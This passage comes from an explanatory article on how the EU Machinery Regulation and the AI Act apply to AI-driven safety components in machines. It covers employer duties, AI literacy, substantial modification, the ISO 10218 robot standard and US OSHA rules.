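| Cybersecurity | Protection against attacks, including on training data | Protection of critical software and data, and against foreseeable malicious attempts |
| Training data | Rules on quality and bias | Nothing specific |
| Quality management, monitoring and incident reports | Separate articles on each | Nothing specific to AI |

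The claim is wrong if it means that the regulation has no obligations aimed at AI. The rules on self-evolving machines and the compulsory outside assessment of self-evolving safety systems were plainly written with AI in mind. The claim is largely right if the emphasis is on "equivalent". For example, a manufacturer could train the forklift's person detector on pictures taken in bright warehouses, and no rule in Annex III specifically requires it to check whether those pictures also represent dim warehouses. The manufacturer would have to find that problem through its general risk assessment.

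If the forklift's braking system counts as self-evolving, Annex III requires the missing record of its safety-related decisions. An authority could use that record to check whether the machine conforms, but the driver and his safety representative couldn't demand it under that rule.

The confederation also worries that lawmakers could narrow the definition of a safety component. Under the current text, a system intended to stop a forklift from hitting people is clearly a safety component, so the danger comes from future changes to the definition or from the condition about outside assessment.

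Moving machinery out of the AI Act caused less delay than the criticism suggests. The same regulation postponed the Act's high-risk rules for other products to 2 August 2028, which is also the deadline for the machinery rules. If machinery had stayed under the Act, it would presumably have had the same extra year. The move did add uncertainty about what the rules will be.

The case for a single set of rules is that a machine's risks are easier to assess together, because whether a wrong setpoint is dangerous depends on the burner, the cut-off and the operator as well as the model. The European Union's stated reasons for the change are the specific nature of machinery and the risk of overlapping laws. EUROGIP explains that a manufacturer should no longer need separate conformity assessments for an AI safety component and the complete machine.

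But the AI Act already had ways to reduce duplicate work. Companies could include AI risks in their existing risk and quality management, and the notified bodies for machinery had planned to check the AI Act's requirements themselves. Their guidance said they wouldn't need full approval as AI assessors. The saving from avoiding a second assessment may therefore be modest. A single regime could still be clearer for manufacturers and no worse for workers, as long as the Commission carries over every relevant safeguard and someone replaces the employer duties in Article 26.

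### What still binds an employer

The AI Act's article on AI literacy still covers ordinary AI systems at work. Since July 2026, it has required employers to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level. For the dryer, that could mean teaching operators the tested moisture range and the learned controller's typical mistakes.

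This duty has an odd gap, because the list of provisions that still apply to high-risk AI in machinery doesn't include the literacy article. Read literally, the Act requires an employer to support training on a controller that saves gas, but not on a network that stops a robot from hitting someone. General safety law still requires training for both, so an employer would be unwise to rely on the gap.

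Employers must also obey the AI Act's prohibitions. For example, a plant may not use AI to infer operators' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban could affect adaptive software designed to detect when an operator is frustrated and take over some of her work.

Article 26 will still apply to certain uses of AI that the Act lists separately from machinery, including some systems that monitor and evaluate workers. If the dryer's plant uses AI to rate operators by their overrides, that software could be high-risk from 2 December 2027 even if the controller isn't. The plant would then have to tell the operators about the software before using it, and assign competent people to oversee it.

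Employers' main duties for the machine itself come from European safety directives and the national laws based on them. They must assess risks, provide suitable equipment, and inform and train workers. EU member states may also add rules to protect people who use machines, as long as those rules don't allow modifications that conflict with the Machinery Regulation. A country could therefore limit how many AI-run units one operator may supervise, which would address operators' lack of time, a problem the AI Act largely leaves out.

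An employer can also take on a manufacturer's duties by changing a machine. Under the regulation, this happens when the employer makes a "substantial modification", a physical or digital change that the manufacturer didn't plan and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require certain new protective measures, such as a guard or device that can't be added without altering the safety control system. Raising the dryer's maximum temperature so far that it needs a second cut-off might qualify, but retraining its controller within the old limits probably would not.

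### Robot standards and the United States

Annex III states goals, and technical standards describe ways to reach them. The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Its first part covers the robot, and the second covers the complete application, including the tool, the workpiece and the surrounding cell. The revision incorporated earlier guidance on people and robots sharing a workspace, such as limits on contact force.

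The standard covers stopping and safe movement much more concretely than the regulation does, but it does not replace rules about AI decisions. A picking robot that moves slowly and gently enough to protect the worker beside it can still keep picking the wrong part. The standard is also voluntary. In Europe, following a standard creates a legal presumption of conformity only once the European Commission has officially listed that standard, and in April 2026 the Commission was still preparing its first such decision under the new regulation.

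The United States has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. Federal workplace safety law places duties mainly on employers, who must keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA has rules on guarding machines and on cutting their power during maintenance, but no standard specifically for robots. It can use a voluntary standard, such as the American version of ISO 10218, as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard.

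Plants that handle large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals have stricter duties. They must have written procedures for managing changes to their technology, equipment and operating methods, and must inform and train the affected operators before starting up a changed process. Replacing a learned controller that runs such a process with a retrained version would arguably count as such a change.
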